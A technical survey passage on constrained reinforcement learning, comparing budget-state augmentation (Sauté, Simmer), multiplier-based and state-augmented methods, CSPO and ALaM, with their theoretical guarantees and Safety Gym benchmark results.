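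Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on prompts from a safety dataset with a cost budget of 10. All responses from Beaver-7B-v3, a model already trained for safety, stayed within the budget, as did 91.04 percent of those from Alpaca-7B, which had no such training. Ji and colleagues prove that an optimal policy is almost surely safe, but a search through a limited number of continuations may not find a safe one. Whether a response counts as safe also depends on the model that assigns the costs.

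A negative result from Ji and colleagues supports the role of the value function. They added the budget to two methods that choose one token at a time, but this did not help. The budget had no influence until it ran out, and by then the methods could not recover. Including the budget is useful only if the agent can anticipate how its present choices will affect it.

InferenceGuard also penalizes a remaining budget of exactly zero, while Sauté allows it. The difference matters when costs come in whole units. In the ten-step example, InferenceGuard's rule would permit only one risky action.

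*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) sets budgets for resources instead of harm. Its agents work over many turns, each of which uses up steps, tokens or calls to other programs. The agent reads its initial and remaining budgets as text. The reward depends on the fraction of the budget used, so one agent can learn to work under different limits.

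### Budgets that continue through training

Sauté resets its budget at the start of every episode, so z contains no record of violations in earlier episodes. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, study an agent that acts continuously and must keep its long-run average cost under a limit. Their added state z is the running sum of cost above the allowed average and carries over through all T steps of learning.

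One approach subtracts the change in a function Φ(z) from each reward, where z is the agent's accumulated excess cost, rather than penalizing the agent only after it crosses a threshold. Φ is zero when z is negative, rises quadratically until z reaches √T, and rises linearly after that. The slope of Φ is the penalty for one more unit of cost, which grows in proportion to past excess costs until it reaches a fixed maximum.

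An ordinary learned multiplier is also a running sum of past excess costs, so the two penalty weights have almost the same formula. But a primal-dual algorithm changes the reward function whenever it updates the multiplier, and the agent can't anticipate that change. In the method of Yu and colleagues, the reward is a fixed function of state, z and action, so the agent can plan for how its actions will affect future penalty weights. The rule for updating z is also known in advance, so the agent doesn't have to learn it from data.

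For problems with finitely many states and actions, Yu and colleagues prove that both the total loss of reward and the total violation during learning grow roughly as √T, with high probability. Their earlier primal-dual method had a bound of order T^(2/3). The new algorithm requires a known lower bound on the slack that some policy can achieve, and it has to plan for every possible value of z. The theory allows for about 23 million values of z in a run of 32,000 steps, the length of their experiments.

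The guarantee covers violations during training, which Sauté's theorems do not, but it bounds only their signed sum, as weak regret does.

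## Scheduling the budget and combining augmented states with multipliers

Sauté RL gives the policy its remaining cost budget and penalizes overspending, but the agent still breaks the limit while it learns. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla and colleagues address this with Simmer, which starts training with a strict budget and loosens it toward the real limit. Simmer needs no multiplier when the limit applies to every episode, but they add it to Lagrangian methods when the limit applies to the average cost.

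### Why a strict budget leaves room for mistakes

In the ten-step example, the real limit is 2 risky actions per episode. Suppose the agent has learned to spend its whole budget at the start of each episode, but still takes the risky action by mistake on 5 percent of the remaining steps. The budget used in training then determines how often it exceeds the real limit:

| Training budget | Episodes with more than 2 risky actions |
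|---|---|
| 0 | 1 percent |
| 1 | 7 percent |
| 2 | 34 percent |

A lower budget makes the agent safer but costs it reward, which is why Simmer raises the budget as the agent improves.

Sootla and colleagues base their argument on experiments, in which lower budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost early in training. They suspect that the policy quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe. However, a low budget cannot help before the agent has learned anything, because an untrained policy has not yet learned to adjust its actions to the budget.

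Simmer also assumes that the agent can solve the task at every budget in the schedule. If reaching a goal always incurs a cost of at least 12, training with a budget of 10 teaches the agent to stay away from the goal. Yu and colleagues point to work by Castellano and colleagues on finding the smallest workable budget, but that work's guarantees cover only tasks with all-or-nothing damage and require a simulator.

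### A controller that adjusts the budget

Simmer sets a new budget after each round of training. Ideally, it would choose the budgets that minimize the total violation of the real limit over the run. Choosing them is difficult because the scheduler receives only the learner's costs and the learner keeps changing, so Sootla and colleagues use two heuristics.

PI Simmer uses a proportional-integral controller, the same kind that PID-Lagrangian methods use for the multiplier, but without the derivative term. The user supplies a schedule of reference budgets b_k. In round k the agent trains with budget d_k, and the program measures its cost c_k. For an average limit, c_k is the mean episode cost, and for an almost-sure limit, it is the highest. The program then computes

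e_k = b_k − c_k

w_k = (1 − τ) w_{k−1} + τ e_k

u_k = K_P w_k + K_I (w_{k−N} + … + w_k) + K_A (v_{k−1} − u_{k−1})

v_k = u_k, clipped to the range from −Δ to Δ

d_{k+1} = d_k + v_k.

The new budget must also stay between the starting budget and the target. The budget rises when the cost is below the reference and falls when the cost is above it. The second line smooths the error, with less smoothing when τ is close to 1. The sum over the last N + 1 rounds makes the controller respond more strongly to errors that persist.

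The K_A term prevents windup. When the controller is already changing the budget by the maximum Δ, the sum can keep growing without further effect and then take many rounds to shrink again. The K_A term counteracts this growth whenever clipping reduces the change.

On the pendulum task, Sootla and colleagues used K_P = 0.01, K_I = 0.005 and τ = 0.995. If the cost exceeded the reference by 10 in every round, these settings would lower the budget by about 0.15 after the first round and 0.6 after the tenth, or about 3.75 in total over the ten rounds, unless Δ or the starting budget stopped the change.

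This controller needs careful tuning, much like a learned multiplier. When Sootla and colleagues raised K_I, the budget changed abruptly, and the controller later reached its clipping limit and could not respond to violations. Without the K_A term, it stayed at that limit. Heavy smoothing kept the budget close to the schedule, but violations continued because the controller filtered out occasional ones.

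### A scheduler that learns when to change the budget

Q Simmer chooses the budget with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. Its states are a fixed list of budgets, and its actions are to move one level down, stay, or move one level up. The reward depends on how the measured cost compares with the current budget:

| Measured cost | Move down | Stay | Move up |
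|---|---|---|---|
| above the budget by at least δ | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| within δ of the budget | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| below the budget by at least δ | −1 | 1 | 2 |

For example, with levels of 10, 15, 20 and 25 and δ = 1, a cost of 18 at level 15 makes moving down to 10 worth 2 and the other two actions worth −1. After each round the scheduler updates its estimate for the current level s and action a:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − ℓ) Q(s, a) + ℓ [ r + max Q(s′, b) ],

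where r is the reward from the table, s′ is the next level and the maximum is over the actions b available there. It chooses the action with the highest estimate 95 percent of the time and a random action otherwise.

A budget that is unsafe early in training may become safe as the policy improves, so old rewards can make the scheduler choose poorly. Sootla and colleagues found that a learning rate ℓ of 0.05 was high enough to phase out those rewards. They chose δ large enough to prevent constant switching between neighboring levels.

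PI Simmer requires, in advance, the budgets and a rough schedule for raising them, while Q Simmer requires only the list of budgets and learns when to raise them. Neither method requires a model of the environment or a feasible starting policy, and neither guarantees safety.

The closest earlier method, by Turchetta and colleagues, uses a teacher program that sets the learner's tolerances and intervenes before the learner reaches unsafe states. The teacher's strategy is trained beforehand, while Simmer adjusts its budget during a single run. Sootla and colleagues prefer the teacher when its strategy can transfer from another task, and Simmer when little is known about a new task.

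### Fewer violating episodes on the pendulum

Sootla and colleagues tested both schedulers on the pendulum task with an almost-sure limit, using Sauté's version of PPO. The cost region lies mostly on one side of the upright position, so the agent has to swing the pole up from the other side. They counted the training episodes that exceeded the limit.

Both schedulers significantly reduced this number compared with Sauté PPO alone and kept it quite low after an initial burst of violations. PI Simmer did better than Q Simmer in these runs, but it had more information, because its schedule specified when to raise the budget.

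This is direct evidence that a method without a learned multiplier can reduce violations during training, although it comes from one simple task. Sootla and colleagues consider the initial burst of violations inevitable for their approach without further assumptions about the environment. A lower starting budget makes it smaller.

### Adding the budget state to Lagrangian methods

In the ten-step example, a policy that takes each risky action with probability 0.2 already earns the most reward that an average limit of 2 allows, so knowing the remaining budget cannot improve on it. If the budget state helps under an average limit, it may therefore do so by making learning easier rather than by allowing a better policy.

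Sootla and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two paths that cross inside a hazardous region. Either path satisfies the cost limit on its own, but a robot that switches from one to the other at the crossing exceeds it. At the crossing, the robot cannot tell from its position how much cost it has already incurred. The budget state provides this information throughout the episode, instead of only through the total cost at the end.

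Sootla and colleagues added the budget state to PPO with a learned multiplier on the pendulum task, using three random seeds and the same settings for every method. The algorithm had trouble converging without the budget state, but once it was added, the mean cost almost never exceeded the limit. Scheduling the budget reduced violations a little further, but made little difference at a budget of 35. They conclude that their schedulers may be redundant for average limits on simple tasks, and acknowledge that tuning could improve the baseline.

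The budget state also made a PID-controlled multiplier more stable on a navigation task where a large hazard lies between the robot and its goal. This experiment also used only three runs. Both experiments kept the learned multiplier, so they show that a budget state can improve Lagrangian training, but not that it can replace the multiplier.

OmniSafe's *Case Study* provides evidence for Sauté PPO, which uses the budget state without a multiplier. PPO with a learned multiplier oscillated and had large maximum violations. PID updates to the multiplier markedly reduced the maximum violations, and Sauté PPO also had smaller ones.

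### Lower cost rates on Safety Gym

On six Safety Gym tasks, Sootla and colleagues combined the budget state, a PID-controlled multiplier and a schedule that raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. They compared this with a PID-controlled multiplier at a constant budget of 25, using five runs per task. Return and cost are averages over the last 15 rounds. The cost rate is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps, given per 100 steps.

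| Task | Simmer: return / cost / cost rate | PID multiplier: return / cost / cost rate |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 25.2 / 24.6 / 1.77 | 26.2 / 25.6 / 2.51 |
| PointButton | 10.4 / 24.4 / 1.83 | 10.5 / 24.0 / 2.56 |
| PointPush | 10.3 / 25.9 / 1.77 | 10.5 / 23.6 / 2.28 |
| CarGoal | 24.0 / 25.3 / 1.78 | 27.5 / 22.7 / 2.55 |
| CarButton | 1.9 / 26.0 / 1.81 | 1.1 / 25.0 / 2.55 |
| CarPush | 8.0 / 17.6 / 1.44 | 6.7 / 19.4 / 2.01 |

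Simmer lowered the cost rate by 22 to 30 percent, but its final policies were not clearly safer. They had a higher cost than the baseline's policies on four of the six tasks, and the differences were small compared with the variation in the results.

The schedule accounts for most of the lower cost rate. Safety Gym episodes normally last 1,000 steps, so a policy that incurs a cost of exactly 25 in every episode has a cost rate of 2.5 per 100 steps. If training is divided equally among budgets of 10, 15, 20 and 25, the average budget is 17.5, which gives a rate of 1.75. The measured rates are close to these two values on most tasks. A PID multiplier with a constant budget of 17.5 would have been a useful comparison for testing whether raising the budget gradually is better than using a stricter one throughout.

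The cost rate also does not measure violations directly. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, instead reports the average amount by which the cost exceeds the limit during training, as a fraction of the limit. With a limit of 25, a run whose cost is always 25 has the same cost rate as one that alternates between 0 and 50, but the first scores 0 on this measure and the second scores 0.5.

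Simmer needs more data because it effectively trains a series of policies. The Safety Gym schedule raised the budget every 200 rounds of 53,248 steps each, so the agent trained for about 32 million steps before the budget reached the real limit of 25.

These experiments used the multiplier throughout, so the lower cost rates don't justify abandoning it. Both PID versions also earned significantly higher returns than the other baselines, which included CPO and methods with an ordinary learned multiplier. A well-tuned multiplier was therefore among the strongest methods compared.

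### A task that no fixed weighting can solve

"State augmentation" also refers to a method that gives the policy the multiplier as an input. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proposes it because some constrained tasks cannot be solved by maximizing any fixed weighted sum of rewards.

The example is a monitoring task with three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0, the agent must move to R1 or R2. From R1 or R2, it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in R1 and at least a third in R2, while maximizing its time in R0. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

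Now suppose the agent earns 1 for each step in R0, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2. The best behavior depends on the weights:

| Weights | Best behavior | Requirements met? |
|---|---|---|
| both below 1 | return to R0 every second step | no, R1 and R2 together get only half the time |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | stay in R1 | no, R2 gets no time |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | stay in R2 | no, R1 gets no time |
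| both equal to 1 | any | only for some of the equally good policies |

The optimal multipliers are both 1, but every policy earns the same weighted reward at these values, so maximizing that reward cannot identify the right policy. The same is true of the ten-step example at λ = 1. Strong duality guarantees that the optimal multiplier gives the correct optimal value, but it does not guarantee that maximizing the weighted reward will find the right policy.

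Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such cases to be widespread. Constrained problems often require a randomized policy, even though a problem with a single weighted reward always has a deterministic optimal policy. When a constrained problem requires randomization, several policies must be equally good at the optimal multiplier.

However, the argument applies only to plain weighted sums. Müller and colleagues add a bonus for randomness to the Lagrangian, which would solve the monitoring example. With both weights at 1, policies differ only in this bonus, which is largest for the optimal policy of choosing between the two actions with equal probability.

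### Updating the multiplier after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep the plain weighted sum and let the agent switch between policies. During training, they sample many values of the multiplier λ and train one policy π(s, λ) to maximize the weighted reward for each. They don't update the multiplier in this phase.

The multiplier updates begin when the agent carries out the task and never stop. The agent starts with λ = 0, acts for T₀ steps with the current multiplier, then applies the usual multiplier update with step size β, using the average shortfall over those steps. The shortfall is the required reward minus the reward received or, for a cost constraint, the cost minus the limit. Each constraint has its own multiplier.

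The theorem assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint by a positive margin, that rewards are bounded, that each block of T₀ steps gives an unbiased estimate of the long-run average, and that the trained policy is optimal for every λ. Under these assumptions, the long-run averages satisfy all the constraints with probability one, and the expected reward is within βB²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds the shortfall in a single step.

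A smaller β therefore reduces the possible loss of reward but also makes the multiplier react more slowly. In the monitoring task, λ₁ must rise from 0 to 1 before the agent will stay in R1. This takes a total shortfall of 20 visits with the published settings of β = 0.5 and T₀ = 10, and would take 200 with β = 0.05. Because this initial shortfall is fixed, its effect on the long-run average shrinks toward zero as the number of steps grows.

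In the experiment, the agent switched between never staying in R1 and always staying there, depending on whether λ₁ was above 1. Neither policy solves the task alone, but over 1,000 blocks the agent spent a third of its time in R1. A standard primal-dual method also alternated, but it had to relearn its policy at every switch. In one case λ₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 blocks, and the policy changed about 8,000 blocks later. The multiplier kept growing during this delay, which led to larger temporary violations.

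Giving the policy the multiplier as an input removes this relearning delay, but the multiplier still rises and falls. The experiment makes it hard to judge how large the improvement is, because the primal-dual method used a multiplier step of 0.0025, 200 times smaller than the state-augmented method's.

In a larger test, the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four different regions. All 100 runs met these requirements over 200,000 steps. The task had no other reward to maximize, so it did not test whether the agent can earn a nearly optimal reward while satisfying the constraints.

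### What the two augmented states record

The budget state z and the multiplier state λ both contain information about past costs, but they use it differently:

| | Budget state z in Sauté and Simmer | Multiplier state λ |
|---|---|---|
| What it records | the cost the agent can still incur in this episode | the accumulated past shortfall, scaled by β, with a floor at zero |
| When it resets | at the start of every episode | never |
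| How it affects the reward | a penalty once the budget runs out | a weight on every cost |
| What the policy learns | how its actions will change z | the best behavior for a fixed λ |
| What it aims to satisfy | a limit on every episode, or on the average when combined with a multiplier | a limit on the long-run average |

In the ten-step example, an ideal Sauté policy takes two risky actions in every episode. A policy that receives λ takes ten when λ is below 1 and none when it is above 1. If λ is updated once per episode from the episode's total cost, with β = 0.1, an episode with ten risky actions raises λ by 0.8 and an episode with none lowers it by 0.2. The agent therefore settles into a cycle of one episode with ten risky actions and four with none. This averages two risky actions per episode, but the total cost of every fifth episode is five times the limit.

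More frequent updates avoid these extremes. If λ changes after every step, with β = 0.1 and an allowance of 0.2 per step, the agent eventually takes one risky action in every five steps, or two per episode. But because λ starts at 0, its first 13 actions are all risky.

Sampling many multipliers also does not reduce violations during training. The samples can include values near zero, for which the best policy ignores the constraint, so this training mainly suits simulators or tasks where violations do no harm.

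Later work uses the method in communication networks and multi-agent systems. *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression* (2025) trains a policy offline for many network configurations and multipliers, then updates only the multipliers during operation. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends the idea to agents that communicate to coordinate their multipliers. Its experiments update the multipliers with a fixed step size, so the multipliers end close to their optimal values but with some remaining error.

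The user also has to decide which multipliers to sample during training. *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (2026) notes that the original method does not specify a distribution. If training covers only multipliers from 0 to 1 and the task requires 3, the agent will have to act on an input outside its training range.

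## Guarantees and benchmark results side by side

### Proved guarantees

Ni and Kamgarpour compared seven policy-gradient algorithms by the number of samples each needs to bring the reward within ε of the best feasible value. Four of the proofs assume a simulator that returns the reward, cost and next state for any state and action the algorithm chooses. The table omits logarithmic factors and adds how the number of samples changes when ε is halved.

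| Algorithm | Family | Policy class | Samples | Increase if ε is halved | Simulator | Safe start | What is bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD | primal-dual | softmax | ε⁻² | 4 times | yes | no | average violation, at most about ε |
| PD-ANPG | primal-dual | Fisher non-degenerate | ε⁻³ | 8 times | yes | no | average violation, at most about ε |
| C-NPG-PDA | primal-dual | Fisher non-degenerate | ε⁻⁴ | 16 times | no | no | average violation, at most zero |
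| PD-NAC | primal-dual | softmax | ε⁻⁶ | 64 times | no | no | average violation, at most about ε |
| CRPO | switching | neural softmax | ε⁻⁶ | 64 times | yes | no | average violation, at most about ε |
| LB-SGD | log barrier | relaxed Fisher non-degenerate | ε⁻⁶ | 64 times | no | yes | every iterate, with high probability |
| RPG-PD | primal-dual | log-linear | ε⁻¹⁴ | 16,384 times | yes | no | the last iterate |

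The algorithms cannot be ranked directly by their exponents, because the proofs cover different kinds of policy. A log-linear policy applies a softmax to a weighted sum of fixed features. The relaxed Fisher condition is the sensitivity condition of the LB-SGD theorem. The unrelaxed condition also rules out parameter changes that do not affect the action probabilities.

The simulator column also matters for safety. Violations during training do no harm in a simulator, so a bound on the average violation is usually enough there. PD-NAC, C-NPG-PDA and LB-SGD can learn from ordinary episodes, so they could in principle train on a physical system, but only LB-SGD protects the system while it learns.

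### Primal-dual rates since CRPO

In 2021, CRPO's 1/√T bound on constraint violation improved on the T^(−1/4) bound of a primal-dual algorithm from 2020. Newer primal-dual algorithms have removed that advantage. PD-ANPG and C-NPG-PDA both need fewer samples than the ε⁻⁶ listed for CRPO with a neural network. C-NPG-PDA does so without a simulator and reduces the average violation to zero instead of ε. For finite problems, CRPO needs about ε⁻⁴ samples, while the table lists ε⁻² for NPG-PD. CRPO still has the practical advantage of not requiring the user to choose an initial multiplier or a multiplier step size.

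RPG-PD instead improves on the older bounds by guaranteeing that the last policy satisfies the constraints, but its bound of ε⁻¹⁴ is by far the worst in the table.

LB-SGD keeps every policy feasible during training with high probability, but it needs about ε⁻² times as many samples as C-NPG-PDA, or 100 times as many at ε = 0.1 if the constants are equal. C-NPG-PDA guarantees only zero average constraint violation, so cautious policies can offset unsafe ones.

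### Guarantees in which violations cannot cancel

Several results that do not appear in that comparison bound violations more strictly, or bound them for every episode:

| Method | Learned multiplier | Conditions | What is bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual algorithm of Müller and colleagues | yes | finitely many states and actions | the sum of all violations grows more slowly than the number of episodes |
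| *Safe Primal-Dual Optimization with a Single Smooth Constraint* | yes | one smooth constraint, safe start | every iterate |
| CRPO | no | one constraint, finite problem, exact estimates | the sum of all violations, of order √T |
| C-TRPO | no | finite problem, exact values, infinitely small steps, safe start | every iterate |
| State-augmented algorithm of Yu and colleagues | no, but the state holds a similar running sum | finite problem, known lower bound on the slack | the signed sum of violations, roughly √T |
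| Sauté RL | no | infinite penalty, some policy that always stays within budget | every episode of the optimal policy |

Two of the methods with a learned multiplier prevent cancellation, and one method without a multiplier does not. Removing the multiplier is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a strong guarantee during training. The methods that keep every iterate feasible all start from a safe policy and take steps that cannot leave the feasible set.

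Algorithms that learn a model of the environment can also guarantee safe training. Ni and Kamgarpour point to constrained upper-confidence reinforcement learning, which has proofs of convergence and safe exploration with high probability. One version assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities, but later versions for fixed-length episodes do not. Other model-based methods use Gaussian processes or Lyapunov functions to keep exploration safe but do not guarantee that the learned policy performs well. In complex environments, computing an accurate model can take too much computation.

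### Barriers and multipliers on nine robot tasks

Belouadah and colleagues tested IPO and eleven other algorithms on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks: five locomotion tasks with speed limits and four navigation tasks with hazards. Each run lasted 10 million steps, divided into 500 epochs, with five seeds per task. IPO exceeded the cost limit of 25 on eight of the nine tasks.

The table shows five of the twelve. CSPO (Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization), the paper's own method, keeps the learned multiplier and adds a correction to it. Each entry gives the return, then the cost, over the last 100 epochs. The averages are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

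| Task | CSPO | PPO, learned multiplier | PPO, PID multiplier | C-TRPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 3,043 / 18.0 | 3,124 / 26.6 |
| Humanoid | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,417 / 26.4 | 5,451 / 15.9 | 6,270 / 30.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 / 15.5 | 1,841 / 24.6 | 2,798 / 24.2 | 2,749 / 15.3 | 1,826 / 23.8 |
| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 | 1,597 / 23.2 | 186 / 27.1 |
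| Swimmer | 91 / 4.8 | 64 / 30.5 | 67 / 24.7 | 68 / 16.5 | 45 / 25.6 |
| CarButton | 0.70 / 23.4 | 0.52 / 25.8 | −1.36 / 32.7 | 0.65 / 34.8 | 1.13 / 34.7 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 23.1 / 28.3 | 27.4 / 27.1 |
| PointButton | 10.2 / 24.4 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 6.5 / 28.9 | 7.9 / 28.6 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 19.3 / 24.8 | 23.4 / 27.5 |
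| Tasks over the limit | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Clearly over the limit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The last row counts a task as a failure only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for its cost lies above the limit of 25. Belouadah and colleagues count any average above the limit as a failure, so a cost of 25.1 ± 3.7 counts the same as a cost of 34.8. Without the borderline cases, the learned multiplier fails on only one task, but IPO still fails on six.

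CSPO is the only method in the table that met the limit on every task. Among the methods that met the limit, it also had the highest return on every task except HalfCheetah, where the PID multiplier's return was 39 percent higher. C-TRPO reliably met the limit on the locomotion tasks but exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks.

These results favor multipliers over the plain log barrier. They are not conclusive about switching or budget-state methods, because the twelve algorithms include neither CRPO nor Sauté RL. Of the twelve, C-TRPO is the closest to a switching method because it has a recovery phase.

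### Safe episodes in a grid world

Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) ran a smaller comparison in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*. An agent moves toward a goal in a grid of one, two or three rooms, taking steps of slightly random length. Each step inside a marked area incurs a cost of 1, and the budget is 5 per episode. The researchers trained each algorithm for 500,000 steps with ten seeds and counted the training episodes in which the agent reached the goal within the budget.

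In the one-room version, PPO and TRPO with PID multipliers did best, and more than 80 percent of their episodes were safe and successful by the end of training. IPO looked promising halfway through but later failed to keep its episodes within the budget.

With two or three rooms, most existing algorithms had either high reward and high cost or low reward and low cost. Only Girstl and colleagues' method, SafeDSR, reached the goal safely in more than 60 percent of episodes with two rooms and more than 30 percent with three. SafeDSR also uses a learned multiplier, but it predicts reward and cost separately and applies the multiplier only when it chooses an action. The agent therefore does not have to relearn its value estimates when the multiplier changes.

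The failures had more to do with exploration than with the constraint. PPO with a PID multiplier reacted so strongly to the marked areas that it often got stuck in a corner. SafeDSR chose a random action a quarter of the time, which helped it find a way around. Training the existing algorithms for five times as long did not improve them much.

### CSPO: adding the present excess to the multiplier

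CSPO addresses the delay in the learned multiplier by adding a term that responds immediately to a violation. The weight on cost becomes

λ + α max(0, J_C − d) / ‖∇J_C‖²,

where α is between 0 and 1 and ‖∇J_C‖ is the length of the cost gradient. The second term disappears as soon as the policy is feasible again, so it does not change the solution of the constrained problem.

Dividing by the squared gradient makes the policy move further when the cost is nearly flat and less when the cost changes steeply with the parameters, where a long step would overshoot the limit. To first order, a step of unit size along the correction alone removes a fraction α of the excess cost, however steep the cost is.

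In the ten-step example, the cost gradient is 1, so the correction is α times the excess and acts like the proportional term of a PID multiplier, but only above the limit. With α = 0.85, which Belouadah and colleagues used for locomotion, the first peak falls from 3.00 to about 2.6. With α = 0.3, which they used for navigation, it falls to about 2.8.

CSPO shortens violations but does not prevent the first overshoot. As with a PID multiplier, the correction is zero at the limit, so λ still has to build up from past violations. CSPO provably approaches a stationary point of a local version of the problem in about ε⁻⁶ updates, but the convergence theorem does not bound the violations along the way.

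Belouadah and colleagues also counted violations during training for CSPO and five other methods with multipliers. Each entry below gives the number of violations, then the average number of epochs the method took to return to the limit.

| Task | CSPO | PPO, learned multiplier | PPO, PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 123 / 5.2 | 122 / 14.0 | 135 / 8.9 |
| Humanoid | 101 / 4.9 | 140 / 9.7 | 124 / 6.5 |
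| HalfCheetah | 40 / 8.2 | 110 / 26.3 | 118 / 9.3 |
| Hopper | 13 / 2.3 | 83 / 20.7 | 114 / 9.5 |
| Swimmer | 20 / 4.4 | 28 / 8.7 | 116 / 12.8 |
| CarButton | 116 / 4.5 | 214 / 11.8 | 108 / 12.3 |
| CarGoal | 117 / 4.2 | 141 / 7.2 | 148 / 6.1 |
| PointButton | 104 / 3.7 | 83 / 5.1 | 125 / 5.0 |
| PointGoal | 66 / 3.1 | 112 / 7.1 | 144 / 6.5 |

The number of violations must refer to epochs over the limit, not separate periods of violation, because on Ant 122 separate violations lasting 14 epochs each would fill about 1,700 epochs, and a run has only 500. On this reading, CSPO was over the limit in an average of 78 epochs per task, compared with 115 for the learned multiplier and 126 for the PID multiplier.

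On Ant, CSPO and the learned multiplier spent almost the same number of epochs over the limit. CSPO seems to have crossed it about 24 times for 5 epochs each, and the learned multiplier about 9 times for 14 epochs each. Whether short, frequent violations are better than long, rare ones depends on the application. The table does not show how large the violations were.

### ALaM: a separate multiplier for every state

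A single multiplier puts the same weight on cost in every state, which can make a robot too cautious in open space and too bold near a hazard. Some methods therefore replace it with a neural network that outputs a multiplier for each state. These multipliers oscillate even more than a single one, because an overshoot in one state spreads to similar states.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* proposes ALaM to stabilize them. Let F(x) be the expected future cost from state x minus its limit, and let λ(x) be the multiplier for that state. ALaM adds a quadratic penalty with factor ρ to the policy's objective, so the weight on cost in state x is max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)). As in CSPO, part of this weight, here the ρF(x) term, responds immediately to the current excess.

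ALaM also changes how the network is trained. An ordinary gradient step on the network's parameters can change the multiplier by the wrong amount or in the wrong states. ALaM instead computes a target value for each multiplier, the same max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)), and fits the network to these targets by regression.

The ten-step example shows the effect of the penalty with a single multiplier. With λ = 0 and ρ = 5, the best policy for the penalized objective is x = 2.2, where the weight 5 × 0.2 equals 1. The multiplier update sets λ to 1, and the best policy moves back to x = 2. One update is enough, but only because the policy reaches its optimum between updates. In the experiments, the multiplier network was updated only once every 200 policy steps, which gives the policy some time to adjust.

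A theorem shows that the multipliers converge and that any limit of the policies is optimal. It assumes that optimization is exact at every update, that the network can represent every multiplier function, and that the reward is concave and the cost convex in the policy. The concavity and convexity conditions do not generally hold for neural-network policies.

The experiments used eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, five seeds and 4 million steps. They compared ALaM, combined with the off-policy algorithm SAC, with SAC versions of the learned multiplier, the PID multiplier and the multiplier network, and with two on-policy methods, CRPO and P3O. The strict form of the constraint allows no future cost from any state, but the experiments relaxed this limit to a discounted cost of 0.1.

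ALaM had the best combination of return and cost when results were rescaled and averaged over the tasks. The learned multiplier and the ordinary multiplier network oscillated strongly. The PID multiplier oscillated less but often earned less reward. CRPO and P3O had trouble meeting the constraint even on the easier goal tasks, and violated it severely on the button tasks. Replacing the regression with ordinary gradient ascent made ALaM oscillate more and perform worse.

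This is one of the few direct comparisons between CRPO and stabilized multipliers, but it is a hard test for CRPO. On-policy algorithms such as CRPO discard their data after each update, so they have much less to learn from in 4 million steps than SAC does. CRPO was also designed to limit the average cost of an episode, not the future cost from every state.

### Tuning and training length

Belouadah et al. and Milosevic et al. both tested PPO with a learned multiplier, PPO with a PID multiplier and C-TRPO on several of the same tasks, using the same cost limit, number of seeds and training length. The table gives the returns from the C3PO experiments first, then those from the CSPO experiments.

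| Task | Learned multiplier | PID multiplier | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,210 and 3,134 | 3,205 and 3,190 | 3,019 and 3,043 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,033 and 1,841 | 3,036 and 2,798 | 2,841 and 2,749 |
| Humanoid | 5,814 and 6,415 | 5,877 and 6,417 | 5,746 and 5,451 |
| Hopper | 240 and 607 | 1,657 and 1,579 | 1,621 and 1,597 |
| PointGoal | 9.4 and 21.8 | 6.1 and 6.4 | 19.3 and 19.3 |

The PID multiplier and C-TRPO each gave similar returns in both sets of experiments, with differences of about 10 percent at most. On Hopper and PointGoal, the learned multiplier's return was more than twice as high in one set as in the other. Different settings or unlucky seeds could explain this, and the spread between seeds on Hopper was large. A new method can therefore look much better or only slightly better than a learned multiplier, depending on which run it is compared with.

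The PID multiplier's returns on navigation tasks were consistently low in the CSPO experiments, but they may understate what it can achieve. In the Simmer experiments, it earned 26.2 on PointGoal under the same limit of 25, about four times its return in the CSPO ones. Its returns in the Simmer experiments on PointGoal, PointButton and CarGoal were slightly higher than CSPO's returns on tasks of the same names.

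Sootla and colleagues used the older Safety Gym and trained for more than three times as long, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But training length cannot fully explain the difference, because the ordinary learned multiplier reached 21.8 on PointGoal in 10 million steps. The PID gains probably did not suit these tasks. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* cites an empirical study by Spoor and colleagues to support its claim that PID updates often fail to beat ordinary ones, which would also be consistent with PID gains needing to be tuned for each task.

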